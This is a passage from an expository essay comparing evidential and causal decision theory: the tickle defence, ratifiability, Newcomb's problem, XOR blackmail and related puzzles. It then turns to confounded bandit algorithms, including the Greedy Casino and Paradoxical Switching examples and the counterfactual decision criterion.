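The weights on the confounder are now the same for every action, as they are under an intervention, so EDT and CDT rank the actions identically. Philosophers say that the inclination screens off the action from the confounder, meaning that once the agent knows its inclination, the action adds no information about the lesion. The agent doesn't have to find out whether it has the lesion, but it does have to regard every option as possible, because step 2 divides by P(a | t), and an agent that is certain it won't smoke has no probabilities conditional on smoking.

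Suppose that 90% of carriers of the lesion feel an urge to smoke but only 10% of other people do, and that seven in eight people with the urge smoke, compared with one in eight people without it. These numbers reproduce the smoking rates in the original example. Out of 1,000 people, 260 have the urge, and 180 of those are carriers. Someone who notices the urge should therefore raise the probability of having the lesion from 20% to 69%, and the probability of cancer from 20% to 57%. But among people with the urge, 69% are carriers whether they smoke or abstain. Under EDT, smoking is now worth 10 − 56.9 = −46.9 and abstaining −56.9. For a person without the urge who would enjoy smoking just as much, the values are +3.0 and −7.0. Smoking is better by 10 in both cases, as it is under causal decision theory.

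### How much the inclination can miss

The derivation assumes that the lesion has no influence on smoking except through the urge, but the recommendation survives a small leak. The 13.3-point limit from the original example still applies, but now among people with the same urge. An agent that follows EDT smokes as long as

P(lesion | smoke, t) − P(lesion | abstain, t) < (10/100) / 0.75 = 0.133

Suppose that, among the 260 people with the urge, 90% of carriers and 85% of non-carriers smoke. Carriers then make up 70.4% of the smokers and 60% of the abstainers. The gap is 10.4 percentage points, and smoking is still better by 2.2. If only 80% of non-carriers smoke, the gap is 18.7 points, and abstaining is better by 4.1. A ten-point difference in behaviour between people who feel the same urge is enough to bring back the evidential agent's original mistake. This difference is enough because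 few people with the urge abstain, and an unusual choice is strong evidence about whatever influenced it.

Newcomb's problem leaves much less room for error. Taking both boxes gains $1,000, while the possible prize in the other box is $1,000,000, so under EDT a player takes both only if choosing one box raises the probability of the million by less than 0.001. According to Khan, Eells thought his argument led to taking both boxes, since the predictor relies on the same beliefs and desires that the player knows about. That is right if the player's self-knowledge is complete. But if choosing one box still raises the probability of the million by even one percentage point, the same agent would smoke and take one box.

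### What people may not know about their choices

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes knowing one's own mind. He objected that a decision theory should also advise agents who fall short of this. Casper makes a similar point about AI systems: the defence fails for any agent without a model of itself good enough for introspection. Outward signs can sometimes replace introspection. A person who has never bought many cigarettes has some evidence of lacking the urge, for example. (Bandit algorithms that take a learner's inclination as an input use a related idea.)

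Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, cites a reply to Lewis by the philosopher Paul Horwich. Horwich argues that people judge actions relative to beliefs, which may themselves be irrational. A smoker who abstains because of poor self-knowledge may therefore be making the right choice given a faulty belief. This reply defends EDT as a rule for turning beliefs into choices, but the smoker still gives up a harmless pleasure without any benefit.

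A lesion could also influence the deliberation itself. Eells assumed that an agent would think this effect too small to matter, because training and other influences on its rationality would outweigh it. That is plausible for most genes. In a 2010 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a gene that makes people chew gum could hardly have evolved to work through their reactions to a newly published medical study, and more likely works through a liking for gum. But if a lesion affected, over decades, which arguments people find convincing, and so made some people more drawn to EDT than others, a person could know all their urges and still learn something about the lesion from the conclusion they reach. Casper notes that the same problem arises if the agent thinks it belongs to a group whose members all decide by a similar procedure.

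Finally, someone can stipulate that the correlation holds for the final choice, even among people with identical urges. Step 1 is then false by assumption. Horwich answers that such cases are too unrealistic for anyone's intuitions about them to carry much authority. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reject EDT but agree that the smoking lesion treats it unfairly, since the example only works if the agent doesn't know its own desires. They recommend that philosophers abandon the example. The causal decision theorist Brian Skyrms conceded in 1980 that the defence "can be pushed very far, but not, I think, far enough."

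### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey proposed a repair that doesn't mention common causes. An agent, he argued, should not pick the action that looks best before it has decided. It should pick one that will still look best once it has taken the decision into account. A choice is ratifiable if it remains best on the supposition that it is the one adopted. If d_a is the decision to do a, then a is ratifiable when, for every alternative b,

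Σ_y P(y | a, d_a) u(a, y) ≥ Σ_y P(y | b, d_a) u(b, y)

The formula treats deciding and acting as separate events, so that a person can decide to abstain and then smoke after all. Suppose the correlation in the smoking lesion is with the decision, and that such a slip carries no further information about the lesion. The figures from the original table then give:

| Supposing the person has decided to | Chance of cancer | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
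|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 42.5% | −32.5 | −42.5 |
| Abstain | 9.4% | +0.6 | −9.4 |

A person who has decided to abstain probably doesn't have the lesion, and so might as well smoke. Abstaining is therefore not ratifiable, but smoking is.

The rule also eliminates one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where only taking both boxes is ratifiable. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, a player who has decided to take one box should expect $950,000 from doing so and $951,000 from taking both. A player who has decided to take both should expect $51,000 from doing so and $50,000 from taking one.

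These results depend on whether the correlation is with what people decide or with what they do. If the lesion is correlated with whether people smoke, a person who decides to abstain and then smokes has the same 42.5% chance of cancer as any other smoker. Smoking would be worth −32.5 and abstaining −9.4, so abstaining would be ratifiable after all. Likewise, if the predictor foresees slips as well as decisions, one-boxing is ratifiable.

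Sometimes no option passes the test. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who reliably predicts where she will be, has already chosen a city. Khan assigns 10 to survival and a cost of 1 to the journey:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
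| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Whether she decides to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, Death is probably in the city she has chosen, and she would then prefer the other. Unmodified EDT avoids this difficulty and recommends staying, because she will probably die either way and staying saves the cost of the journey. Some causal decision theorists recommend using a random device that sends her to Aleppo with a probability slightly below one half, which would be a ratifiable choice.

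### Beliefs that change during deliberation

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in detail how an agent comes to know its own mind. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent's probabilities for its own actions keep changing. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of taking both boxes rises or falls in proportion to how much better or worse that option currently looks:

dP(both)/dt ∝ EU(both) − EU(one)

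Leaning towards an option is evidence about the forecast, so the player recalculates the expected utilities while deliberating. In Skyrms's model, an evidential player who starts out undecided ends up most likely to take one box, with some remaining probability of taking both, so EDT still disagrees with CDT. Eells tried to fix this by adding an urgency to act. Simon Huttegger objected that an agent's urgency has little to do with its preferences.

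Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, adds a second process. As Khan explains it, the player learns more during deliberation about the beliefs and desires that drive the choice, and so the choice becomes weaker evidence about the box. The probability of the million given one box and its probability given both boxes move towards each other until they meet. If they move at the same speed from 0.95 and 0.05, the player's estimates change as follows:

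| Chance of the million if taking one box | Chance if taking both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The player leans towards taking one box until the gap between the two probabilities falls below 0.001, and then leans towards taking both. The speed of each process affects how likely the player thinks the million is at the end, but not the final choice.

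For this to work, the gap has to close almost completely and must not open again. Deliberation also has to continue even if the player becomes certain of taking one box before the gap has closed. Once the player is certain, the probability of the million given taking both boxes is undefined, and Huttegger fills it in from the values it had just before.

Huttegger does not claim that the gap always closes. A player may think the predictor knows more than they do about how they decide, and deliberation can't reveal those hidden factors. This is a large exception. If the predictor has been right about 95% of people who deliberated to the end, a new player has good reason to expect the correlation to survive their own deliberation.

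Khan shows that the method also gives unstable advice in Death in Damascus. The woman is indifferent when the probabilities that Death is in Aleppo, given that she stays and given that she flees, add up to 0.9. If the two probabilities move towards each other at the same speed, their sum never changes, so her starting beliefs determine her choice. If they start at 0.01 and 0.99, they meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, and she becomes certain to stay. If they start at 0.01 and 0.85, they meet at 0.43, where staying is worth 4.3 and fleeing 4.7, and she becomes certain to flee. She would end up with the causal theorists' mixed choice only if the probabilities moved at exactly the right relative speeds, or if she started with that mixture and with beliefs that already added up to 0.9. Khan concludes that this approach reconciles EDT and CDT in Newcomb's problem but not in general.

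### Price on deliberation and prediction

Price thinks an evidential agent who gives up smoking has made a mistake about probability, not about how to choose. The population's figures are evidence for an observer predicting what somebody will do, but not for a person who is still deciding, because, in a phrase Price takes from Wlodek Rabinowicz, "deliberation crowds out prediction". If someone claims to know in advance what an agent will do, the agent can make the claim false by doing something else. Price argues that a deliberating agent therefore cannot treat its action as correlated with anything it could in principle know beforehand. The agent's probabilities for its own actions are then no evidence about what caused those actions.

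He proposes that an agent should act on a correlation only if it would remain when a random device made the choice. If people were assigned at random to smoke or abstain, nobody would expect the lesion to be rarer among those assigned to abstain, so the agent should ignore the correlation and smoke. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on the predictor. A predictor who studies personality or brain states would do badly against players who follow a random device, so the player should take both boxes. If the predictor is a seer who foresees even random choices, the correlation remains and the player should take only one box.

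Price goes further and proposes that causal dependence is the evidential dependence that remains from a deliberating agent's point of view. On this view, the contents of the box would causally depend on the choice if the predictor were a genuine seer, so CDT would also recommend taking one box. The causal decision theorist James Joyce argues that a one-boxer who finds the million has wasted $1,000, since the money would have been there anyway. Price denies this, saying that a player who had taken both boxes would have found the opaque one empty.

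To support this view, Price describes a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100 and a correct bet on tails pays $50. A reliable source with a crystal ball says that the coin comes up tails in 99% of the cases in which the player bets. Given this information, betting on heads has an expected value of $1 and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis held that such foreknowledge should override known chances. Price argues that someone who accepts this has little reason to reject evidence from an equally reliable seer in Newcomb's problem. Lewis set aside crystal-ball cases and said he had no firm views about them.

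The weak point in Price's argument is the inference that if people can defy a prediction, there is no correlation. They may still usually do as predicted. A carrier could always refuse a cigarette, but four in five carriers smoke, and if the lesion works partly through their reasoning, their choices are evidence of the lesion. The random test leaves out this evidence because, much like an intervention, it replaces the agent's usual way of choosing. It gives the right answer about smoking, but only to an agent that already knows what would happen under random assignment.

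*Egan and Agents* offers an alternative for agents who cannot dismiss the correlation. Its main example, borrowed from Price, is a chocolate lover who learns that the early stage of a migraine makes people eat chocolate. To compare eating with abstaining, the person has to treat each option as good evidence about whether a migraine is coming. But whether one is coming is already settled, so one of the two options must be misleading evidence. The paper proposes that the agent notice this in advance and compare the options using made-up conditional probabilities, with a migraine equally likely whether the agent eats or abstains. The chocolate lover then eats the chocolate, and the same procedure applied to Newcomb's boxes makes taking both worth $1,000 more than taking one. To use the procedure, the agent must already know that its choice doesn't influence the hidden fact, and EDT was supposed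 to work without such causal knowledge.

### Ahmed's defence of EDT

Arif Ahmed argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that rational choice doesn't need causal information. In his view, if EDT gives advice at least as good as CDT's without using such information, it is the simpler theory and there is no reason to add causes to it. He therefore divides the supposed counterexamples to EDT into those where the two theories agree after all and those where EDT does better.

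The medical cases belong to the first group, for reasons close to Eells's. Ahmed relies on two premises. "Mental causation" is the premise that the undesirable condition affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires before the decision. "Transparency" is the premise that the agent knows enough about those beliefs and desires that the choice provides no further evidence about them. The agent need not be certain of either premise, and Ahmed calculates how confident the agent must be for the argument to work.

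Ahmed doesn't extend this defence to every correlation. If two prisoners resemble each other in how they reason, as well as in what they want, one prisoner's choice remains evidence of the other's even given full knowledge of beliefs and desires. If each can take $1,000, and gets $1,000,000 only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone, EDT recommends leaving it whenever the probability that the other will choose the same way is above 50.05%. Ahmed thinks real people can be in this position, and that EDT's advice to them is correct.

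His case against CDT includes a problem called Betting on the Past, in which Alice must accept one of two bets on the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Take Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Alice cannot influence the past, and Bet 1 pays more whether the proposition about the past is true or false, so CDT recommends it. But if her choices have sufficient causes in the past, the proposition is false if she takes Bet 1, and she loses $1, while she wins $1 if she takes Bet 2. Knowing her own desires would not change this, because the correlation follows from what the proposition means. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment grants that Ahmed's examples support EDT but holds that Newcomb's problem supports CDT, and so proposes a third theory.

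Ahmed takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, Wells quotes his view that the greater wealth of one-boxers is "a strong argument for one-boxing in the standard Newcomb case". Wells answers with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes, who also tend to take one box, so one-boxers are richer only because they had better opportunities. Players who know their own eye colour get no further evidence about the opaque box from their choice, so EDT tells them to take both boxes. Wells argues that the original problem is similar if the predictor scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. Players there don't know whether they have the property, but if they did, EDT would again recommend both boxes.

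### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a problem in which self-knowledge does not help an evidential agent at all. A homeowner hears a rumour that the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how the homeowner would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

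- There are no termites, and the homeowner will pay.
- There are termites, and the homeowner will not pay.

The letter explains this rule. (XOR, or "exclusive or", means one or the other but not both.) A homeowner who receives and trusts the letter can conclude that paying would mean there are no termites and refusing would mean there are. Under EDT, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so the homeowner pays.

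Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a mistake because the payment has no effect on the termites. Suppose that 10% of houses have termites. People who would pay get letters only when their houses are sound, and lose an average of 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $100,900. People who would refuse get letters only when they have termites, and lose an average of $100,000. Both groups have termites equally often, but anyone who can predict the payers well enough can repeatedly collect money from them.

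The tickle defence fails here because there is no confounder. Termites don't make anyone more or less inclined to pay. As in the earlier example of the two coin tosses, the correlation exists because the letter depends on both the termites and the forecast, and the homeowner has learned that the letter was sent. Whatever the homeowner's inclination *t*, the probability of termites is 0 given the letter and payment, and 1 given the letter and refusal. Huttegger's two probabilities therefore cannot converge unless the homeowner stops trusting the letter. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, ratifiability doesn't help either, because a homeowner who expects to pay still prefers paying. This assumes that the predictor foresees the payment itself. If the forecast covered only the decision, a homeowner who had decided to pay could infer that the house was sound and keep the $1,000. Casper turns the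 smoking lesion into a problem of the same form by having an all-knowing predictor announce that the agent either has the lesion and will smoke, or doesn't have it and won't.

An evidentialist can answer that the averages include people who got no letter, whereas the homeowner did get one. Among people who got the letter, everyone who paid has a sound house and everyone who refused has lost a million dollars. The same comparison favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so a person who accepts it there needs a reason to reject it here. Price wrote before XOR blackmail appeared, but his random test also seems to favour paying. If the predictor can foresee the result of a random device that the homeowner consults after opening the letter, every homeowner whose result is "pay" will have a sound house.

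The evidentialist can add that before any letter arrives, EDT instead recommends committing to refuse, if the agent can bind itself, because the commitment is no evidence of termites and saves an average of $900. The dispute is then whether an agent without such a commitment should choose what is best given the letter or follow the policy it would have adopted in advance. Causal decision theorists face a similar question when they grant that a player should become disposed to take one box but still recommend taking both.

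Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the conflict by using their own theory, functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results. An agent that follows it refuses to pay, smokes, and takes one box. But the agent needs to know which parts of the world depend on its decision procedure.

Wells describes a case in which evidential agents do worse even though everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor, assumed here to be perfect, forecasts the player's choice and sets a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the forecast is "free", and off if it contains the bill and the forecast is "pay". Otherwise a second coin toss sets it.

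An evidential player who sees the light will pay for the box whether the light is on or off. If it is on, paying would mean the box certainly contains the cheque, for a gain of $3,000, while taking the box for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000. An evidential player who foresees this will spend $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then take the box for free, and lose $1,000 on average. A causal player looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. An evidential player would gain the same if it could commit to taking the box for free before seeing the light.

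## Learning by trial when a hidden factor shapes inclinations

The tickle defence depends on an assumption about how much an agent's inclination reveals about the hidden factor. An agent that faces the same kind of choice many times doesn't need this assumption, because it can note what it is inclined to do, sometimes do something else, and record the results. Computer scientists study such repeated choices as bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits").

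In a bandit problem, a player pulls one of several arms in each round and receives a reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward that the player doesn't know. The player has to spend some rounds exploring arms that may be bad and other rounds exploiting the arm that looks best so far. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost compared with making the best choice every time. If the best arm's average reward is 0.5 and the player pulls an arm that averages 0.3, that round adds 0.2 to the regret. A good algorithm makes fewer mistakes as it learns, so its regret grows more and more slowly.

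Bandit algorithms avoid the error of the evidential agent that trusted the hospital's records. They choose arms using only past rewards and random draws, so nothing hidden in the current round can influence the choice. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains that the conditional probabilities an agent estimates from its own interactions are also causal probabilities. A bandit algorithm assigning treatment at the hospital would learn that the treatment helps.

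Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl showed in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015) that an algorithm can estimate these causal averages correctly and still earn much less than it could. Their examples are two imaginary casinos.

### Greedy Casino

A casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half of its customers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half of the time. Without knowing it, sober customers prefer M1 when the lights are off and M2 when they blink, and drunk customers prefer the reverse. The casino has discovered this pattern. Its machines can sense whether a customer is drunk, and they set their chances of paying out accordingly:

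| | Customer prefers | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, lights blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally common. Someone who watches customers play freely will see both machines pay out 15% of the time, the average of 10% and 20%. The law requires at least 30%, so a state inspector checks the machines by assigning customers to them at random. Each machine then pays out at its average rate across all four situations, which is exactly 30%, and the casino passes.

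Neither set of figures gives a reason to choose one machine over the other. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tried four standard bandit algorithms on the casino, and none did better than choosing by coin toss. But a customer who always plays the machine they don't prefer wins 50% of the time when sober and 40% when drunk, or 45% on average.

### Paradoxical Switching

In the second casino, customers have the same preferences but the payouts are different:

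| | Customer prefers | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights off | M1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sober, lights blinking | M2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights off | M2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | M1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

When customers play freely, M1 pays 0.40 and M2 pays 0.15. When an inspector assigns machines at random, the order reverses, with M1 paying 0.35 and M2 paying 0.375. The observed gap of 0.25 in favour of M1 is the sum of a causal effect of −0.025 and a selection term of +0.275.

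An evidential agent that takes its probabilities from watching other customers will play M1 every time and win 35% of its bets. A causal agent that relies on the inspector's figures will play M2 every time and win 37.5%. Both would do better if they considered their own preferences. A customer who prefers M1 should play M2, which pays an average of 0.60 instead of 0.40, and a customer who prefers M2 should play M1, which pays an average of 0.30 instead of 0.15. Always playing against the preference wins 45% of the time, while always following it wins 27.5%.

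### The regret decision criterion

Let X be the arm that an agent is inclined to pull, and let Y_a be the reward it would get in the current round from pulling arm a, whatever its inclination. A standard bandit algorithm looks for the arm with the highest E(Y | do(a)). Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose that an agent inclined to pull arm x should instead choose

argmax_a E(Y_a | X = x)

They call this the regret decision criterion, because the agent asks whether it would regret following its intuition. When a differs from x, the quantity is counterfactual, because it concerns what people inclined to pull one arm would have won by pulling another.

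The randomised payout is an average of these quantities over all inclinations:

E(Y | do(a)) = Σ_x E(Y_a | X = x) P(X = x)

Averaging hides any difference between people with different inclinations. In Greedy Casino, M1 pays 0.15 to people who prefer it and 0.45 to people who prefer M2, but the inspector sees only the average of 0.30. An agent that knows its inclination can always ignore it, so the best policy that uses inclinations is never worse than the best policy that doesn't.

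With only two arms, the agent can calculate the counterfactual payouts from existing records. Someone who freely pulls arm a wins just as often as if an experimenter had told them to pull it, so E(Y_a | X = a) equals the observed payout E(Y | X = a). That leaves one unknown in the equation above. If b is the other arm,

E(Y_a | X = b) = [E(Y | do(a)) − E(Y | X = a) P(X = a)] / P(X = b)

In Greedy Casino this gives (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45 for each machine. In Paradoxical Switching it gives (0.375 − 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.60 for M2 and (0.35 − 0.40 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.30 for M1. A gambler who had both the inspector's figures and the record of free play would know how to play before placing any bets.

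The same calculation shows that the criterion improves on a randomised trial only when the best action differs between inclinations. At the hospital, patients whom the doctors are inclined to treat recover with a probability of 0.58 if treated and 0.48 if untreated. For the other patients, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.72. Treatment is better by ten percentage points in both groups, so a doctor who uses the criterion treats everyone, as would a doctor who had read the results of a trial.

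### Causal Thompson Sampling

A gambler without the inspector's figures has to learn the missing payouts by trial. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl adapted a standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, for this. The standard version keeps a probability distribution for each arm's payout rate. Each distribution starts wide and narrows as wins and losses accumulate. In each round, the algorithm draws a random value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore still sometimes pulls arms with few results, but rarely those that have clearly done badly.

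Causal Thompson Sampling keeps a separate distribution for each combination of arm and inclination. It works as follows:

1. Before play begins, use the observed payouts of other players to fill in the estimates for following each inclination.
2. In each round, note the inclination x.
3. Look up the estimated payouts for following x and for going against it.
4. Subtract the absolute difference between these two estimates from 1, and use the result as a weight for the arm that looks worse. The other arm has a weight of 1.
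5. Draw a random value for each arm from its distribution for inclination x, and multiply it by the arm's weight.
6. Pull the arm with the higher product, and add the win or loss to the record for that arm and that inclination.

Once the estimates in Greedy Casino are accurate, the weight is 1 − |0.45 − 0.15| = 0.70, so the algorithm reduces every draw for the preferred machine by 30%. This speeds up learning when the early estimates are right but could slow it when they are wrong. The paper supports the weighting with simulations, not a proof.

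Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated 1,000 trials in each casino and repeated this 1,000 times. Besides standard Thompson sampling and their own version, they tested one that simply treats the inclination as an observed fact about each round, called a context. The mean regret was:

| | Standard | Inclination as context | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Casino | 150.47 | 11.03 | 0.94 |
| Paradoxical Switching | 83.56 | 13.39 | 4.71 |

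The experiments measured regret against a chooser who knows whether the customer is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. This standard is usually hard to meet, but in both casinos going against the inclination is best in all four combinations of these conditions, so an agent that knows only its inclination can meet it.

The standard algorithm's results are close to those expected from the payouts. In Greedy Casino, it wins 30% of the time instead of 45%, so it should lose about 150 over 1,000 trials. In Paradoxical Switching, it would lose 75 by always playing M2 and 87.5 by choosing at random. Its actual loss is between the two because 1,000 trials are too few to detect a difference of 0.025 reliably. More practice would not help much, since even with a perfect estimate of the average payouts, the algorithm would still lose 0.075 per round.

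### Whether this is just a contextual bandit

Treating the inclination as a context removes most of the regret by itself. It achieves 93% of the causal version's improvement over standard Thompson sampling in Greedy Casino and 89% in Paradoxical Switching. Its regret of 11.03 in Greedy Casino corresponds to about 37 wrong pulls out of 1,000, compared with about three for the causal version.

This supports an objection in the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS published for *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*. One reviewer said that if the player can observe an intention before pulling an arm, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, a familiar problem in which the player learns something relevant before each choice. The reviewer also asked why only the causal version had access to other players' payouts. According to the paper, every simulated player had this information,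 but only the causal version could use it.

In their reply, the authors agreed that a contextual bandit algorithm can solve the problem by treating intent as a context, and said that this was the essence of their proposal. They claimed three further contributions: distinguishing the intended action from the executed one, showing how to use observational data to give a bandit algorithm a head start, and combining both ideas in an algorithm that performed better. A footnote in the paper adds that not every variable is safe to use as a context, as in Pearl's example of a factor that creates a misleading correlation when an analyst holds it fixed.

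The reviewer was right about the decision rule. After many rounds, a contextual algorithm's average reward for arm a under inclination x estimates E(Y_a | X = x), whether or not its designer thinks in terms of counterfactuals. The causal analysis is useful for interpreting other people's records. The casino's log records which machine each customer played and whether they won, but not which machine they wanted to play. Customers who played freely played the machine they wanted, so the log can fill in half of the table. The gap between 11.03 and 0.94 therefore measures the combined value of those records and the weighting, not the value of the criterion. A fairer comparison would give the context version the same records.

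Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) return to the objection in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. They rename the rule the counterfactual decision criterion and argue that an intended action differs from a context. An ordinary context is present however the agent acts, whereas an intention normally becomes the action, and a randomised experiment discards it. The agent has to interrupt itself to separate its intention from its action. This is a good reason to collect information that a designer might overlook, but the computation is the same as with an ordinary context. Their algorithm, Ctf-UCB, runs a separate copy of a standard bandit algorithm for each intended action.

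Running separate copies has a cost, which another NIPS reviewer had asked about. What happens if the inclination has nothing to do with the payoffs? The agent then learns the same thing several times over. With K arms and T rounds, the standard algorithm (UCB, which favours arms whose payouts are still uncertain) has a regret of at most about C√(KT log T), for some constant C. If inclination x occurs in T_x rounds, the copies together have a regret of at most

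Σ_x C√(K T_x log T) ≤ CK√(T log T)

The guarantee is worse by a factor of √K, or about 1.4 with two arms and 10 with a hundred. In return, when there is a confounder, the agent avoids a loss that would keep growing. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee state that an algorithm that ignores inclinations can lose at least 0.5 per round, and give Greedy Casino as the example. With the casino's payouts, such an algorithm loses only 0.15 per round. A loss of 0.5 would require machines that always pay when customers go against their preference and never pay when they follow it.

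### The link to the tickle defence

The criterion conditions on the inclination, as the tickle defence does. The defence has to assume that the hidden factor influences the action only through the inclination. A bandit algorithm makes this true by design, because it picks the arm using nothing but the inclination, past results and random numbers. It follows that

P(y | a, x) = P(y | do(a), x)

and so EDT and CDT recommend the same arm. In Paradoxical Switching, two agents that disagreed about M1 and M2 when they relied on other people's figures both switch once they take their own inclination into account.

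Experimenting also meets a requirement of the tickle defence, that every action have a nonzero probability given the inclination. Customers who play freely never go against their preferences, so watching them doesn't show what would happen if they did. An agent can find out by sometimes overriding its inclination.

The smoking lesion also differs from the casino problem in that smoking is the better choice with or without the urge. In the casino, a customer's inclination affects which machine is better, so customers who know their own inclination earn more money in addition to correcting a mistake about probabilities.

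This depends on the casino responding to what makes customers prefer a machine, rather than to the machine they end up playing. If the machines could foresee which one a customer would finally play, after any switch, and paid 0.15 on that one, the customer would gain nothing by switching. The inclination would no longer screen off the action from the hidden state, as also happens in Newcomb's problem when the predictor knows more than the player about how the player decides.

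### Combining records, experiments and trials

With more than two arms, the records of free play and of a randomised experiment no longer determine the counterfactual payouts. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, illustrate this with a casino that has four machines and four equally common inclinations:

| Customer prefers | Machine 0 pays | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays | Machine 3 pays |
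|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Machine 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Machine 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Free play pays 0.20 on every machine, and random assignment pays 0.40. The best strategy is to play the machine after the preferred one (and machine 0 after machine 3), which pays 0.60. The records of free play supply the four numbers on the diagonal, and the experiment supplies the average of each column, which leaves twelve unknown numbers and only four equations.

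Forney and colleagues prove that an agent can estimate all twelve counterfactuals by noting its intent and then choosing an arm at random. This matters for causal inference more broadly, since researchers had thought experiments could estimate such counterfactuals only in special cases, such as a choice between two actions. For example, an experimenter can find out which drug a doctor is about to prescribe and assign one at random before the doctor acts. This avoids having to go back in time and give the same patient a different drug.

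The paper's algorithm then uses all three kinds of data to learn faster. If the agent has good estimates for three cells in a column, it can calculate the fourth from the column's average. Suppose it knows that machine 0 pays 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 to customers who prefer machines 0, 1 and 2. Since the average is 0.40, the machine must pay 4 × 0.40 − 1.00 = 0.60 to those who prefer machine 3. A second method solves the same equation, but uses results from another machine to work out how common the inclination is. The algorithm combines both estimates with the agent's own results, giving more weight to values with less variance.

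In simulations of 3,000 rounds, repeated 1,000 times, this algorithm had a mean regret of 42.23 in the four-machine casino, compared with 65.04 for the 2015 approach, which uses only the agent's own results and the records of free play. In a four-machine version of Paradoxical Switching, where the machine with the best average is the right choice for only one of the four inclinations, the figures were 36.91 and 64.70. The second method probably contributes little, because an agent that observes its inclinations can count how often each one occurs. Most of the gain probably comes from knowing the column averages.

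Confounded records can also help an agent that sees relevant facts missing from the records. Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020) prove this for a class of contextual bandits in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*.

### Later extensions

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee extend the criterion to sequences of decisions, in which each action also affects the situation the agent faces next. In one of their examples, a computer system manages a shop's stock. A fully automatic system decides whether to reorder based on the inventory. A semi-autonomous system also asks what the human manager intends to do, since that intention may reflect things the system can't observe. Doing the opposite of what the manager intends has an expected reward of 0.9 per step, compared with 0.1 for following the manager.

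Here the inclination belongs to a person, and the system that overrides it is a separate program. This is probably the most practical version, because a program can record a doctor's or manager's intended decision more easily than most agents can observe their own. Removing the human can therefore make the system worse, even when the human's decisions are bad. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and optimality, and propose planning under a limit on how often the system may ask for human input. In Greedy Casino, a system that could ask about the customer's preference in half of the rounds would win 37.5% of the time, midway between the 30% it would win without asking and the 45% it would win by asking every round.

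Other recent work studies which counterfactuals an experiment can measure. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) builds on a 2025 paper by Raghavan and Bareinboim. An ordinary experiment replaces an action's value for everything that depends on it. Counterfactual randomisation can change the value that reaches some of the action's effects while others still receive the original. For example, a hospital might randomise the drug a patient receives while the nurses still see what the doctor meant to prescribe. Some counterfactual quantities are well defined, but no available experiment can measure them. An agent can't learn a policy by trial if the policy depends on randomisations the agent can't carry out.

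### When the inclination is hidden or changes

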